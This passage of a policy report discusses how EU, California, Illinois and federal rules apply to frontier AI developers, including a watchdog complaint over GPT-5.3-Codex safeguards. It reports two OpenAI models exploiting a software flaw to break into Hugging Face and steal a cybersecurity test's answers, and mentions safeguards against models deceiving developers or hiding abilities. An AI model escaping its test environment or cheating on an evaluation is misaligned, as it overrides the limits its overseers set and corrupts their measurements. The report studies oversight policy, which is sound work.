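Frontier developers often keep such figures secret. If the start-up does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk falls to a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In this example, that is 30 times lower than the threshold based on the original figure. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present. It also notes that who made a modification may depend on who controls the weights. If a customer fine-tunes a model through OpenAI's API, OpenAI might therefore count as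 the modifier.

The division is similar in California. SB 53 applies to the company that trained the frontier model, while the chatbot laws apply to the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users. This arrangement makes sense for protecting children. The start-up can ask a user's age and contact a parent, while OpenAI may have only a safety identifier for that user. OpenAI can test whether the model encourages self-harm, which the start-up may be too small to do well.

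A law aimed at operators works badly when the operator is dishonest or beyond the law's reach. The Chinese studio that used Claude to play invented people on dating apps had all the information about its customers but did not want to protect them. Anthropic had to find the deception itself, and such a law would not have required it to look.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but does not specify which safeguards they must use. A dispute over what compliance means became public five days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the special safeguards that its framework requires for models with High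 cyber capability. These safeguards are meant to prevent models from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

OpenAI's documents support part of the complaint. The company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity and wrote in the model's system card that this activated "the associated safeguards". The dispute is over whether those included the safeguards against misaligned behaviour.

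OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts agreed.

This reply has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. Second, OpenAI clarified the wording in the safety report that accompanied the model, but it could have done so beforehand, because SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, thought the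 original wording was unambiguous.

SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but not a failure to follow the framework. If a court read the framework as the Midas Project does, OpenAI could therefore have broken the law while honestly believing that it had complied. The court would set the penalty according to severity, up to $1 million per violation.

The complaint appears to have had no public outcome. Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty, and the office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, which is a separate matter from the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The available evidence shows a serious disagreement about what the framework means but does not prove a violation.

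The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this sort of difficulty in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objecting that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In September 2026, California passed two laws to set up a framework for independent AI audits and a register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

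Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to do so. The audits do not start until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor could have examined OpenAI's autonomy tests before the complaint, but an audit cannot clarify an unclear framework.

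### Federal practice

No general federal law governs when a company may release a frontier model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, on cybersecurity and frontier models, relies on voluntary cooperation and rules out mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for companies that agree to it. Companies may still feel pressure to agree, as OpenAI probably did before the GPT-5.6 preview.

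In late September, Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed an accord that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". Amodei signed for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Trump said the companies would "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would presumably face criticism but no fine.

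The administration has also tried to stop states from setting the rules that federal law lacks. A December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so until Congress or a court intervenes, California can still penalize OpenAI for failing to publish a safety report, even though OpenAI faces no federal penalty for declining a safety test.

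### Models used only inside a laboratory

Rules that take effect at release do little about a model that a developer is still testing or uses only for its own research. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. They had reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

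OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself. SB 53 did not require it to, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. One could argue that the break-in fits this category, but that is far from certain.

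Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so other companies that might be in danger would not see them.

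The duty to follow the framework also applies before release. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a model that reached the Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. After the break-in, several experts said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) that the models might have crossed that threshold. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed but acknowledged that the framework's wording left room for dispute. Nolan's article describes the framework as a voluntary commitment, but California law requires OpenAI to keep the promises it chooses to make in it.

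California has meanwhile turned to older laws that apply whether or not a model has been released. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sent OpenAI a subpoena, he said companies must prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks during testing as well as in service (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). His lawsuit alleges a public nuisance and unfair business practices. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had described the attack as a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments. The court has yet to decide whether these laws fit the case. Even if they do, a reporting rule could warn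 others earlier than a lawsuit, which comes after the harm.

In August, in the last days of the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face even if it caused no deaths and less than $1 billion in damage. Calvin welcomed this part of the proposal because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. A more cynical view was that OpenAI was advertising the power of its unreleased models while taking credit for restraint. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

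Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would go much further. It would require frontier laboratories to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises, and it would let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would apply to internal use, so a company could not avoid it by not releasing the model. Amodei opposes a general pause.

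David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, often to the disadvantage of competitors. Anthropic could benefit because it can afford evaluators and legal staff more easily than a new rival can. But the waiting period would also slow Anthropic's own research, and a law limited to frontier laboratories would not apply to most small companies. The charge is more plausible if the competitor being harmed is about to train its first frontier model than if it is a start-up that buys access through an API.
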